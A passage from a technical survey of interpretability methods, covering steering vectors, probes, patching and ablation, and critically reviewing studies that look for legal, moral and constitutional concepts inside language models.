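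Yu and colleagues found a problem similar to the surface-cue problem in Gemma 3 4B. They built a steering vector from the average difference between activations for correct and wrong answers, and tested it on questions about social bias and safety. The vector steered the model toward whichever answer it had already assigned the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

The probes had a similar weakness. The researchers trained some on pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer and others on pairs in which it preferred the wrong one, always labelling the correct answer as positive. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the model's correct preferences chose correct answers more often than a baseline that used the model's own probabilities, while those trained on its wrong preferences did so less often. On science questions, one probe for Qwen2.5-7B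 reached 78% accuracy after being trained only to pick the more probable of two wrong answers. The direction meant to represent correctness apparently represented largely what the model already preferred. A legal direction fitted to cases that the model gets right could have the same problem, so its test set should include cases where the model prefers the wrong outcome.

### The patching illusion

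Minimal pairs do not help if the researcher patches along a direction fitted to other data. In the surface-cue example, take a passage with activation $(1, 1)$ and a source passage that lacks the fact but keeps the phrase, $(-1, 1)$. The model gives both passages the same answer, $m = 2$. Patching the score along the difference of means nevertheless produces

$$(1, 1) + \frac{(2, 1.6) \cdot (-2, 0)}{6.56}\,(2, 1.6) \approx (-0.22,\ 0.02),$$

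and $m$ drops to about 0.05. The two passages had the same value of $s$, but the patch changed it anyway, because the direction combines $c$ and $s$.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem and calls it an interpretability illusion. One part of the direction varies with the concept but has no influence on the output. The other part can influence the output but is dormant, meaning it does not normally vary with the concept. The difference in the first part determines the size of the patch, and the patch activates the second part, which changes the output. This makes it look as if the researcher has found where the model uses the concept. Makelov and colleagues showed that such directions can exist in theory and also found them in language models.

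In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept as good. They attributed the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

The dispute is partly about what should count as finding a concept. If a model spreads a concept over many coordinates, a useful direction may well combine parts that look inactive on their own. The toy case is easier to judge because replacing the whole activation $(1, 1)$ with $(-1, 1)$ leaves $m$ at 2. When a patch along one direction has a large effect and a patch of the full activation has none, the effect probably comes from a combination of values that neither passage produced. Researchers should run both patches on passages that were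 not used to find the direction.

### Do the best detectors also steer best?

Detecting a concept and shifting it can require different directions, even in simple geometry. Suppose that English sentences have activations between $(0, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$, and that adding $(8, 1)$ turns each one into the activation of its Chinese translation. The second coordinate alone separates the languages perfectly, so the detection direction is $(0, 1)$. The translating direction, $(8, 1)$, is about 83 degrees away. The two languages' scores along the translating direction overlap, so it would be a poor detector.

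Beaglehole and colleagues make the same point with a drawing, but their experiments mostly had the opposite result. Directions learned by telling concepts apart usually steered Llama and Gemma models, even when the task was to answer in Mandarin or rewrite Python code in JavaScript. The researchers found this surprising, since telling English from Chinese requires no ability to translate.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far the two tasks differ. They used a family of directions,

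$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Increasing $\lambda$ moves the direction from the covariance-corrected end of the family towards the difference of means. They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with side effects held equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best directions for steering lay at least as close to the difference of means as the best directions for probing.

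In the surface-cue example, the covariance-corrected direction, $(2, 0)$, reads the fact perfectly but has no effect on the output. The difference of means steers only because it includes the phrase, so its effect on the output does not show that it is the true direction of the concept. Sadeghi and Becker held side effects equal on neutral text, but note that disruption to the task itself could still differ.

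Beaglehole and colleagues, however, found that directions from regression and from recursive feature machines were better than the difference of means at turning Python into JavaScript. Chanin and colleagues found that directions from a linear classifier changed more answers than simple averages did. These studies used different tasks and did not match side effects in the same way, so it isn't clear which formula would work best in a legal study. The safest approach is to try several and report detection and steering separately.

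Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions between models, using linear maps fitted to neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. The steering directions kept less of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 model pairs, although most pairs were inconclusive by the standards the researchers had set in advance. A probe for F16 that transfers between models would therefore be weak evidence that the models use F16 in the same way.

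### Causal heads and consistent heads

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the parts of a model that consistently represent a concept are also the parts that produce its answers. They studied seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and cause and effect, in four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts came in three formats: questions in English, questions in another language and multiple choice.

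One ranking of the attention heads used the patching test, which measures a head's effect on the answer. A second ranked heads by how similar their outputs were for prompts about the same relation, whatever the prompts' format. Adding up the outputs of the top heads in the first ranking gave a function vector, and doing the same for the second gave a concept vector. The two lists of the top 20 heads shared at most four heads in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

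The function vectors depended heavily on the prompts' format. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In one test, the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with French translations, and Llama 3.1 70B would otherwise have translated "salty" into French. Adding a function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. Adding one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because the answers in those prompts began with one. The corresponding concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from open-ended prompts and 35 points when taken from multiple-choice prompts.

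Concept vectors could strengthen a relation that was already present but could not introduce one, so they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Similarly, a legal direction that gives consistent scores across paraphrases might look as if the model does not use it when the test starts from a passage without the concept. A researcher who chooses a direction because it steers well might also pick one that works only for a particular style of question.

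### Steering vectors and SAE features

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors contain the features that researchers associate with their concepts. The study covered 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of one small model, Gemma 2 2B. Shukla used an SAE to break each vector into features and checked whether the top 20 included the feature for the intended concept. The top 20 included it for at most 0.4% of concepts, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. The vectors with the strongest effects on behaviour were nearly at right angles to the features for their concepts.

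Where vectors from the simpler methods did seem to match SAE features, most of those features concerned formatting and syntax. That is consistent with the surface-cue problem, but the test depends on the SAE as much as on the vectors. Even a perfect steering vector would fail this test if the SAE had split the concept into several narrow features or had no good feature for it. An SAE also learns to reconstruct activations from ordinary text, while a steering vector is a difference between activations and may not decompose into features in the same way.

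A steering vector can also have a large effect without being closely aligned with a feature's direction. If the cosine between the two is only 0.05, a vector 100 units long still moves the activation five units along the feature's direction. The results are therefore good evidence that successful steering does not identify a particular SAE feature, but weaker evidence that the steering vectors miss the concepts altogether.

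### When steering fails on a concept the model uses

Failed steering can mislead too. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict failures with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activation to get a predicted token. Before layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the logit lens never gave the right next item in sequences such as the days of the week, but a small neural network trained on the activations could predict it 91% of the time at layer 5.

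Steering with the difference of means had no effect on these sequences at layer 13 but worked at layer 24, two layers from the end. The model completed 78% of the sequences correctly without any steering, so later layers must have worked out the answer from something in the earlier ones. The failure at layer 13 therefore does not show that the information there was unused. (The network's early success is less conclusive than it looks, since a flexible probe may have learned to work out the next day itself.)

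Billa found a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 between the logit lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect across 24 simpler concepts and five models. Every correct answer was a single token. No single next token stands for "a laboratory could identify the blend", so the method would need adapting before it could predict whether F16 will respond to steering.

The choice of token matters as well as the choice of layer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers slightly changed the tokens and layers from which they extracted the vectors. Failure to steer with a vector from one token position and one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a legal concept.

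The effect of steering also depends on how consistently the model gives the same answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions that they had answered wrongly. Steering raised the refusal rate by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept giving the same wrong answer. If the same is true of legal questions, a test that uses only clear cases could miss a direction that matters in borderline ones.

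### Backup pathways

Ablation can miss a concept that the model really uses if another part of the model supplies the same information. Suppose that two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, both equal the legal fact $c$, and the model computes

$$m = 2 \times \text{clip}(a + b),$$

where the clip function turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below $-1$ into $-1$. If the fact is present, $a + b = 2$, which the function clips to 1, so $m = 2$. Removing $a$ leaves a sum of 1, and $m$ is still 2. The same happens if the researcher removes only $b$. Removing both brings $m$ to 0. The model uses both coordinates, but neither is necessary while the other is intact.

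Attention often provides such backups, because later tokens can copy information from a passage at layers before the ablation. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues edited their subject's activations at every layer. Editing only one late layer would have left the original information available to attention in every earlier layer.

Models may also compensate for the damage. In a 2022 study of how GPT-2 small works out which person a sentence refers to, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that took over when the researchers removed the main ones. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer could cause another to compensate, and called this the hydra effect. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind their concept vectors might be backups of this kind, but they did not test this.

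Some of the best recent evidence on redundancy comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. They studied SAE features that respond to only one word and its variants. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $w_i$, they deleted it with

$$h' = h - f_i\,w_i$$

and measured the change in the logit of its word. As a control, they deleted random features of similar strength. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested in full, across five models, deleting the word's own feature lowered the logit significantly more than the control did.

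Most of these features were necessary in the statistical sense, but many effects were small. Features for numbers lowered the logit by an average of 0.52, and those for ordinary nouns by 0.06. The results also depended on the SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one type of SAE but in only 9 of 26 with another.

Cho and colleagues also used the logit lens at the same layer to check whether the deletion changed the word's rank among the model's predictions. For two models with SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, the rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features. Other information in the activation evidently made up for most of the loss. With the SAEs for Gemma 2, the figure was 62–71%. A researcher who looked only at ranks in the LlamaScope models could conclude that the features did nothing, although deleting them still lowered the words'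 logits in nearly every layer.

These features stand for words, which are much simpler than legal concepts. A model could represent F16 through "disassemble", "laboratory test" and a general feature for public availability, each of which could partly replace the others. Deleting them one at a time might have almost no effect on a verdict that depends on all three. Deleting them together, or removing F16 at every layer and token, would be a better test of necessity, but a larger deletion is also more likely to remove surface cues. Researchers can limit that risk by fitting the direction to minimal pairs at each layer and comparing the effect of deleting it with that of an equally extensive deletion of random directions.

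## What interventions on legal and normative representations have found

Zhang and Ashley left interventions on their 26 legal factors to future work. The closest evidence comes from experiments on constitutional principles, legal exam questions and moral judgements. Most of these experiments changed what the models wrote, but few had the controls needed to show that the intended concept caused the change.

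### Probing for constitutional principles

A study of United States Supreme Court opinions covered the whole process for legal concepts, from labeling to steering. It appeared in 2026 as a forum post, not a peer-reviewed paper.

The author picked 49 landmark cases with help from Claude Opus, including *Roe v. Wade* and *Brown v. Board of Education*. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the majority opinions and scored, from 0 to 1, how much each of five principles drove the decision: free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Claude Sonnet reviewed the scores and the author checked some by hand. The author reports no independent scores from lawyers, so it is hard to tell how contestable the scores are.

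The prompt gave the models under study the facts and the legal question but not the opinion. It also listed the five principles and asked how the court should rule and which principles should guide it. The author saved the activation at the last token of the prompt, fitted a ridge regression at every layer and calculated $R^2$ by five-fold cross-validation. Each model came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruction-tuned model trained further to follow requests. The models came from several families and had 3 to 32 billion parameters.

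In every model family except Qwen 2.5 32B, probes on the instruction-tuned model beat probes trained on shuffled scores more than 99% of the time. Probes on the base models did not consistently beat the shuffled-score probes. The author concludes that instruction tuning helps models represent constitutional principles.

Another possible explanation is the choice of token. The last token's vector probably reflects the reply the model is about to give, and an instruction-tuned model would name the principles in that reply. A base model might be about to write another exam question, even if it represented the principles while processing the facts. Probing the tokens in the facts would help distinguish the two explanations.

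The cases are also among the most famous in American law. A model could recognise *Roe v. Wade* from its facts and recall its association with privacy, without working out which principle applies. The legal question may also reveal the answer, for example by mentioning the First Amendment. A text-only baseline would show how much the prompt's wording reveals, and a set of invented cases would rule out recall.

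### Why a correlation of 0.882 is weak evidence

Every layer of Gemma 2 27B adds its results to the residual stream, so a probe's score is a sum of contributions that researchers can study separately. In the same study, the contribution of the attention heads at layer 22 had an average absolute correlation of 0.882 with the scores for the five principles.

The author took the directions from the fitted probes and mentions no separate cases for this step, so the correlation almost certainly comes from the cases used to fit the probes. A probe with 4,608 weights can fit 49 labels exactly, so its parts will tend to correlate with those labels too.

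A calculation with pure noise shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an activation is the sum of $K$ unrelated contributions of equal size, each made of $d$ random numbers, and a probe fits $n$ random labels exactly. The correlation between one contribution's share of the score and the labels is then typically about

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (K-1)\,n/d}}.$$

At layer 22, the residual stream is the sum of about 46 contributions from the embedding and the attention and feed-forward outputs of the layers so far. With $n = 49$ and $d = 4{,}608$, $r$ is about 0.82. This is only a rough guide, because real activations are less random than the calculation assumes and the ridge penalty makes the fit less exact. Still, a correlation of 0.882 on the fitting cases could be mostly noise. Recalculating it on held-out cases would be a simple check.

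The author also found that the heads most correlated with the principles mostly attended to words outside a list of obvious keywords such as "speech", "press" and "censor", and took this as a sign of a deeper representation. But these heads were the ones that ranked highest on a correlation that has the same weakness. The objection to Ho's attention study also applies, because a head that attends to a neutral word may indirectly pick up information about a keyword.

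### Patching and steering the principles

One experiment tested whether the activations affect the output by replacing some layers' activations in each base model with those of its instruction-tuned counterpart. Each patched model then wrote opinions on 12 cases. The patch worked as intended only in Gemma 2 27B, where the patched base model named principles much as the instruction-tuned model did. The patched Qwen 2.5 7B named target principles in 10 of the 12 cases, compared with 7 for the instruction-tuned version, so the patch did more than reproduce the instruction-tuned model's behaviour. Most of the other patched models wrote incoherent text, some of it resembling marketing spam.

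Even the Gemma result is not specific to constitutional principles, because replacing whole activations carries over everything in them, including the instruction-tuned model's tendency to answer questions. A better test would patch activations from a due-process case into a base model whose prompt contains a free-speech case. If the base model then named due process, the patch would have to be carrying information about the principle.

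Steering Gemma 2 27B along the probe directions had little effect at strengths of up to 500. The author then set the strength as a percentage of the activation's length. A strength of 10%, about four times the earlier maximum, changed the opinions but left them readable. This implies that the activations were about 20,000 units long and that a strength of 500 was about 2.5% of their length. At 50% and above, the model produced multilingual gibberish or repeated a single character.

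At 10%, pushing towards a principle made it appear in 11 of 25 cases and lowered its rank in 4. Pushing away from a principle removed it in 5 cases but made it more prominent in 7.

If the directions worked as intended, reversing the push should reverse the effect. Pushing towards a principle produced a net gain of $11 - 4 = 7$ cases, but pushing away also produced a net gain, of $7 - 5 = 2$, when it should have produced a loss. If both tests used the same 25 cases, the part of the effect that reverses with the push is $(7-2)/2 = 2.5$ cases, and the part that doesn't is $(7+2)/2 = 4.5$. This calculation is crude because it treats a new mention and a change of rank as equal, but it suggests that much of the effect was a general tendency for the model to mention more principles when disturbed. The prompt listed all five, so they were easy to add. Pushes of the same length in random directions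 would test this, but the author reports none.

For the opinion on *Roe v. Wade*, free expression was absent without steering but appeared with steering in either direction. Steering towards it put it in fifth place, but with a comment that it was not directly relevant. Steering worked better on *Trump v. Hawaii*. Privacy or liberty was in fifth place without steering, disappeared with steering away from it and received a stronger endorsement with steering towards it.

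### A separate direction for each moral judgement

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, calculated a new direction for every question. This is easier than finding a direction for due process, which has to work across many cases. They used 284 minimal pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Lying to save lives is morally …" and "Lying to save face is morally …". Many of the pairs are variants of each other, with "ethically" in place of "morally" or "In general" at the start, so they amount to far fewer than 284 independent tests.

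For each pair of sentences, Liga and Yu subtracted one sentence's last-token activations from the other's at ten layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which the model adds to the residual stream. They then added a small multiple of the difference while the model processed one of the sentences, and measured how the logits of permissive words such as "acceptable" changed relative to those of restrictive words such as "wrong".

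The threshold for success came from running the same procedure on neutral prompts such as "The capital of France is …". On these prompts, 95% of the changes were smaller than 0.078, so a moral pair counted as a success only if its change was larger than that and in the expected direction. The threshold is low in practical terms, since a change of 0.078 would raise the probability of the permissive answer from 50% to about 52%.

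| Steering strength | Successful pairs |
|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.7% |
| −1.0 | 1.1% |
| −0.8 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 20.1% |

The low success rates at negative strengths mostly follow from the scoring rule, because a negative strength pushes against the expected direction. At a strength of 1.0, the success rate was 3.5%, but about 5% of the changes on neutral prompts also exceeded the threshold in one direction or the other, so steering at this strength did not clearly affect moral judgements more than it affected unrelated sentences. The 20.1% comes from a strength above any that Liga and Yu used to set the threshold. They also acknowledge that they chose this strength using the same pairs on which they report the result, which can inflate the success rate.

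The logit difference moved in the permissive direction for 278 of the 284 pairs, but even a random direction would usually pass this test because of how Liga and Yu set it up. Before each test, they tried a small push at each layer and reversed the direction if the answer moved the wrong way. Small pushes have roughly proportional effects, so reversing a direction would usually reverse its effect. Liga and Yu list tests with random and shuffled directions as a next step.

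Even a perfect success rate would not show that there is a shared direction for moral permissibility, because each pair was used to compute its own direction. A direction that makes answers more accepting of lying might not affect answers about stealing, or might represent only the difference between the words "lives" and "face". Researchers could test for a shared direction by averaging the differences over pairs about lying and using the result to steer answers about stealing.

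Liga and Yu obtained much higher figures by nudging individual neurons, which are single numbers in a layer's activations. At two late layers, they chose the neurons that differed most between the two sentences. Nudging one neuron per layer "flipped" 89.1% of pairs, and nudging five or ten flipped all of them. But a flip apparently meant a change above a threshold of 0.039, half the earlier threshold. The model already favoured the permissive answer for 253 of the pairs, so nudging towards permissiveness could have changed its preferred answer for at most 31.

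According to the paper's formulas, nudging ten neurons moved each layer's activation ten times as far as steering along the full direction did, relative to the typical spread of its values. Liga and Yu attribute the better results of the neuron tests to concentrating the intervention on a few neurons, but the larger push could explain much of the difference. They also used a trial push to choose each neuron's sign.

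### Switching off neurons that matter to legal exams

Onami and colleagues worked with actual legal questions. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks, on Chinese, American and Swiss law, along with tests of mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. They estimated the importance of each neuron with

$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's value and $P$ is the probability of the correct answer. If a neuron has a value of 2, and raising it by a small amount raises $P$ by 0.03 per unit, its score is 0.06. This approximates how much $P$ would fall if the neuron were zero.

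The researchers averaged these scores over training questions, set the highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the model on new questions. Accuracy on the legal benchmarks fell to 7.2% or less in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, although some models had scored poorly to begin with. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, whose accuracy on American law fell only from 20% to 15%.

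Scores this low suggest that the models lost more than their legal knowledge and had probably stopped giving usable answers. A model that knew no law but could still choose an option would get some questions right by luck. On PIQA, the common-sense benchmark with two options per question, guessing would score about 50%, but Qwen3-8B scored 0% without its top PIQA neurons.

As a control, the researchers switched off the same number of random neurons. They report that this left performance almost unchanged, but the figures for the Swiss benchmark, LEXam, varied greatly:

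| Model | No intervention | Top neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 4.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8% | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.8% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 18.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.0% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Removing randomly chosen neurons tripled Qwen3-8B's accuracy and cut Gemma 3 12B's by four fifths. Across the three legal benchmarks, this control changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Onami and colleagues do not explain Qwen3-8B's increase. Removing thousands of neurons is unlikely to have improved its knowledge of Swiss law. Perhaps the scoring method had failed to recognise many of its original answers, and the damage changed how it wrote them. Repeating the control with many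 random sets of neurons, and counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones, would make the results easier to interpret.

Switching off the selected neurons gave lower scores than switching off random ones in all 21 combinations, but it is less clear whether the selected neurons are specific to law. In both Qwen models, switching off the top neurons for almost any task ruined performance on nearly every other task too. When the researchers left on the neurons that appeared in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks, the damage was mostly limited to the task used to select the remaining neurons. The number of shared neurons ranged from none of 1,305 in GPT-OSS-20B to 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama 3.1 8B.

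The neurons for the three legal benchmarks overlapped more than most, and in three models, switching off those for one benchmark tended to weaken performance on the other two. Onami and colleagues suggest that some components serve legal reasoning across jurisdictions. But in four models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and common sense. These five benchmarks are all multiple-choice, so some of the shared neurons may handle that format. This explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B less well because its legal neurons overlapped with those for mathematics as well as medicine.

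The neurons in this study are those that raise the probability of the correct answer, whatever the question is about. Unlike a concept direction, they don't score passages for any one concept. Switching off thousands of them removes much unrelated information and can't show what would happen if one legal fact were stronger or weaker. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, many of the important neurons were in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. A probe on the residual stream does not examine those parts directly.

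### Rules, consequences and what they share

Legal argument often contrasts following a rule with achieving a good result. Shi looked for this contrast in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question asked whether an action was acceptable, either "given the social rule that …" or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Within each framing, half of the 720 training examples had "acceptable" as the correct answer. Shi fitted one direction to the framing of the question and another to its correct answer.

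In Qwen2.5-7B, the framing direction's scores correlated at 0.90 with the framing and only 0.03 with the correct answer. On test questions from the same sources, the probe identified the framing every time, but so did a classifier that counted words. On 32 newly written questions, the probe identified the framing of 19, while a search for typical framing words identified 24. Guessing would get at least 19 right about 19% of the time. When Shi held out one source at a time, the probe's accuracy fell to 51.7% on the source whose two framings began with the same words. The direction therefore seems to depend heavily on wording.

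Shi then steered Qwen2.5-7B with a vector about 14% as long as the activation and measured the logits of "acceptable" and "yes" relative to those of "unacceptable" and "no". Steering in the positive direction raised this difference by an average of 2.0 on rule-based questions whose correct answer was "acceptable" and 2.9 on those whose correct answer was "unacceptable". Steering in the negative direction lowered it by 0.6 and 1.4 on the corresponding consequence-based questions. At a smaller strength, the framing direction had an average effect of 1.7, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions, which are too few to show how much random directions vary.

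These results could come from a general push towards "acceptable". Shi argues against this using ten scenarios, each with a rule-based and a consequence-based question that had opposite correct answers. Steering raised the number of correct answers from four to seven on the rule-based questions and left it at eight on the consequence-based questions. But a difference this large, with three answers changed in one group and none in the other, would arise by chance about 21% of the time. Shi also notes that the model may have been too confident about the consequence-based questions to change its answers, which would fit a general push just as well.

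Two of Shi's tables also seem to conflict. For the same model, layer, strength and type of question, one gives an average change of +2.0 and the other −1.1. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect, so Shi does not claim that the model needs them. Shi set aside 220 legal examples but did not use them in the reported results, which leaves open whether the framing direction carries over to law.

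Random directions would be a weak control even if Shi had used hundreds. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, propose comparing a vector with one built in the same way for a rival concept. They chose Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each framework's vector was the difference between the model's activations when prompted to use that framework and when prompted only for a decision and reasons. A separate model then scored every steered answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

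Let $Y_K(v_U)$ be the Kantian score after steering with the utilitarian vector, and define the other scores in the same way. The average specificity of the two vectors is

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U)\big) + \big(Y_U(v_U) - Y_U(v_K)\big)\Big].$$

If both vectors raise both scores by 0.2, the specificity is zero, although each vector would look successful on its own.

Xu and Sun tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight moral dilemmas, and tested their main type of vector on 24 more. Asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered its rival's, with a gap of 0.75 to 1 between the two changes. The steering vectors moved both scores in almost the same way. In every model, their specificity was reliably below 1/12, the smallest effect Xu and Sun had decided in advance to treat as useful. The two vectors sometimes produced word-for-word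 identical answers.

The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be written as $v_K = s + d$ and $v_U = s - d$, where $s$ is half their sum and $d$ is half their difference. If both have length one and the cosine between them is 0.87, the squared length of $d$ is $(1 - 0.87)/2 = 0.065$. The shared part $s$ then accounts for 93.5% of each vector's squared length, and $d$ for the other 6.5%. In the three models, $d$ accounted for 5–8%. The shared part resembled the effect of a prompt that asked for an ethical framework without naming one. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared less and moved answers in different directions, so the test can detect specific vectors when they exist.

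Xu and Sun criticise Shi for attributing the steering effect to framing without using a competing framing as a control. But Shi's direction comes from a contrast between the two framings, so what they share should mostly cancel out. The outcome measure is a bigger problem, because a change in acceptability does not show that the model switched from one kind of reasoning to the other. A Kantian and a utilitarian might both reject a lie for different reasons.

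The same test would suit legal concepts. Xu and Sun found that vectors for a legal and an economic perspective also share a large component, so a vector meant to make a model reason like a lawyer might mostly make it answer like an expert of some kind. F16 (the information could be reverse-engineered) could be compared with F20 (the information was known to competitors), because both favour the defendant. Researchers could steer with each vector and check which factor the model cites in its reasoning. If both vectors made it cite both factors, neither would be specific to its factor, even if both lowered the chance of liability as expected.

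Results from larger models are harder to interpret. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* estimates how far steering could reduce drift in moral reasoning in two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. The estimated reductions at the best layers were 6.7% and 8.9%. These are upper bounds, because the study did not pass the altered activations through the later layers to see what the models would write.

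### Steering with concepts that should not matter

*A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* (2026) reports that steering a model with vectors for irrelevant themes changed its decisions about invented policies at least as often as steering with vectors for ethical concepts relevant to policymaking. How the policy was framed affected the rate of changed decisions more than the kind of concept did. If a due-process vector changes a verdict, it is therefore worth checking whether a vector for an unrelated concept, such as gardening, does too.

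A changed decision is therefore poor evidence that the model connected the concept to the policy. The model may still use relevant concepts, since relevant and irrelevant vectors may have disrupted the decision in the same general way. Checking whether relevant vectors move decisions in the direction their content implies would be more informative than counting changes. Strengthening a concept that favours a policy should make approval more likely, while an irrelevant vector should have no consistent effect.

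*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* shows that a concept that should be irrelevant can still have consistent effects on a model's answers. On a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, vectors for positive emotions moved Mistral-7B's answers to the left, and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right. Two other models were much less useful as tests because they gave fixed answers to 89% and 95% of the statements. Similarly, a legal vector fitted to cases with sympathetic plaintiffs could affect verdicts through the emotional tone of those cases.

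Sometimes researchers want to show that a concept has no effect. A defendant's gender, for example, should not change a verdict. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tested for this in simulated court trials, credit decisions, college admissions and medical diagnoses. They removed explicit mentions of the protected attribute from the text, or made them neutral, and then combined projection with steering:

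$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v + \lambda v.$$

Here $v$ is the vector for the attribute, and $\hat v$ is the same vector with length one. Each case starts from the same neutral point, and $\lambda$, which runs from −1 to 1, sets how far it moves towards one group or the other. The researchers scaled $v$ so that this range matched the strength of the attribute in a separate set of texts.

This method often showed that decisions depended substantially on protected attributes, even when changing the words in the prompt suggested little or no bias. Cyberey and colleagues confirmed some of the hidden bias by changing the text in a different way, and found that steering had little effect on other variables relevant to the decisions. Both checks are stronger than comparing with random directions alone.

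However, the gender vectors are meant to include indirect associations, such as stereotyped traits and occupations. This helps find discrimination through proxies, but the verdict could then change because of the model's associations with an occupation instead of gender itself. Steering also supplies information that the edited text may not contain. It shows how the model would respond to a stronger gender signal, which may differ from how much gender affects its decisions in ordinary cases.

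### The interventions side by side

The controls in these studies differ so much that their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Study | Concept | Model | Intervention | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court study | Five constitutional principles | Gemma 2 27B for steering; several base models for patching | Steering along probe directions; patching from instruction-tuned models | Unsteered output; no random directions reported | Pushing towards a principle made it appear in 11 of 25 cases and lowered it in 4; pushing away removed it in 5 and raised it in 7; patching worked as intended only in Gemma 2 27B |
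| Liga and Yu | Moral permissibility | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Steering with a separate direction for each pair; nudging neurons | Neutral prompts; no random directions | 20.1% success at the best strength |
| Onami and colleagues | None; neurons that matter to each benchmark | Seven models with up to about 20 billion parameters | Setting the top 0.5% of neurons to zero | The same number of random neurons | Legal accuracy of 7.2% or less in 20 of 21 combinations, but the control was unstable |
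| Shi | Rule-based or consequence-based framing | Qwen2.5-7B for the main steering tests | Steering along a probe direction; ablation | Two random directions | Average effect of 1.7 on the logit difference, against 0.8 and 0.6 for the controls; almost no selective effect from ablation |
| Xu and Sun | Kantian and utilitarian ethics | Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Steering with a vector for each framework | The rival framework's vector; random vectors; prompting | Specificity below 1/12 for vectors, against a gap of 0.75 to 1 for prompting |
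| *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* | Ethical concepts relevant to policy | A language model given invented policy decisions | Steering at selected layers | Vectors for irrelevant themes | Irrelevant vectors changed decisions at least as often |
| Cyberey and colleagues | Protected attributes | Language models making four kinds of simulated decision | Resetting and then steering the attribute | Changing the attribute in the text; checks on other relevant variables | Substantial dependence, often where changing the text showed little |
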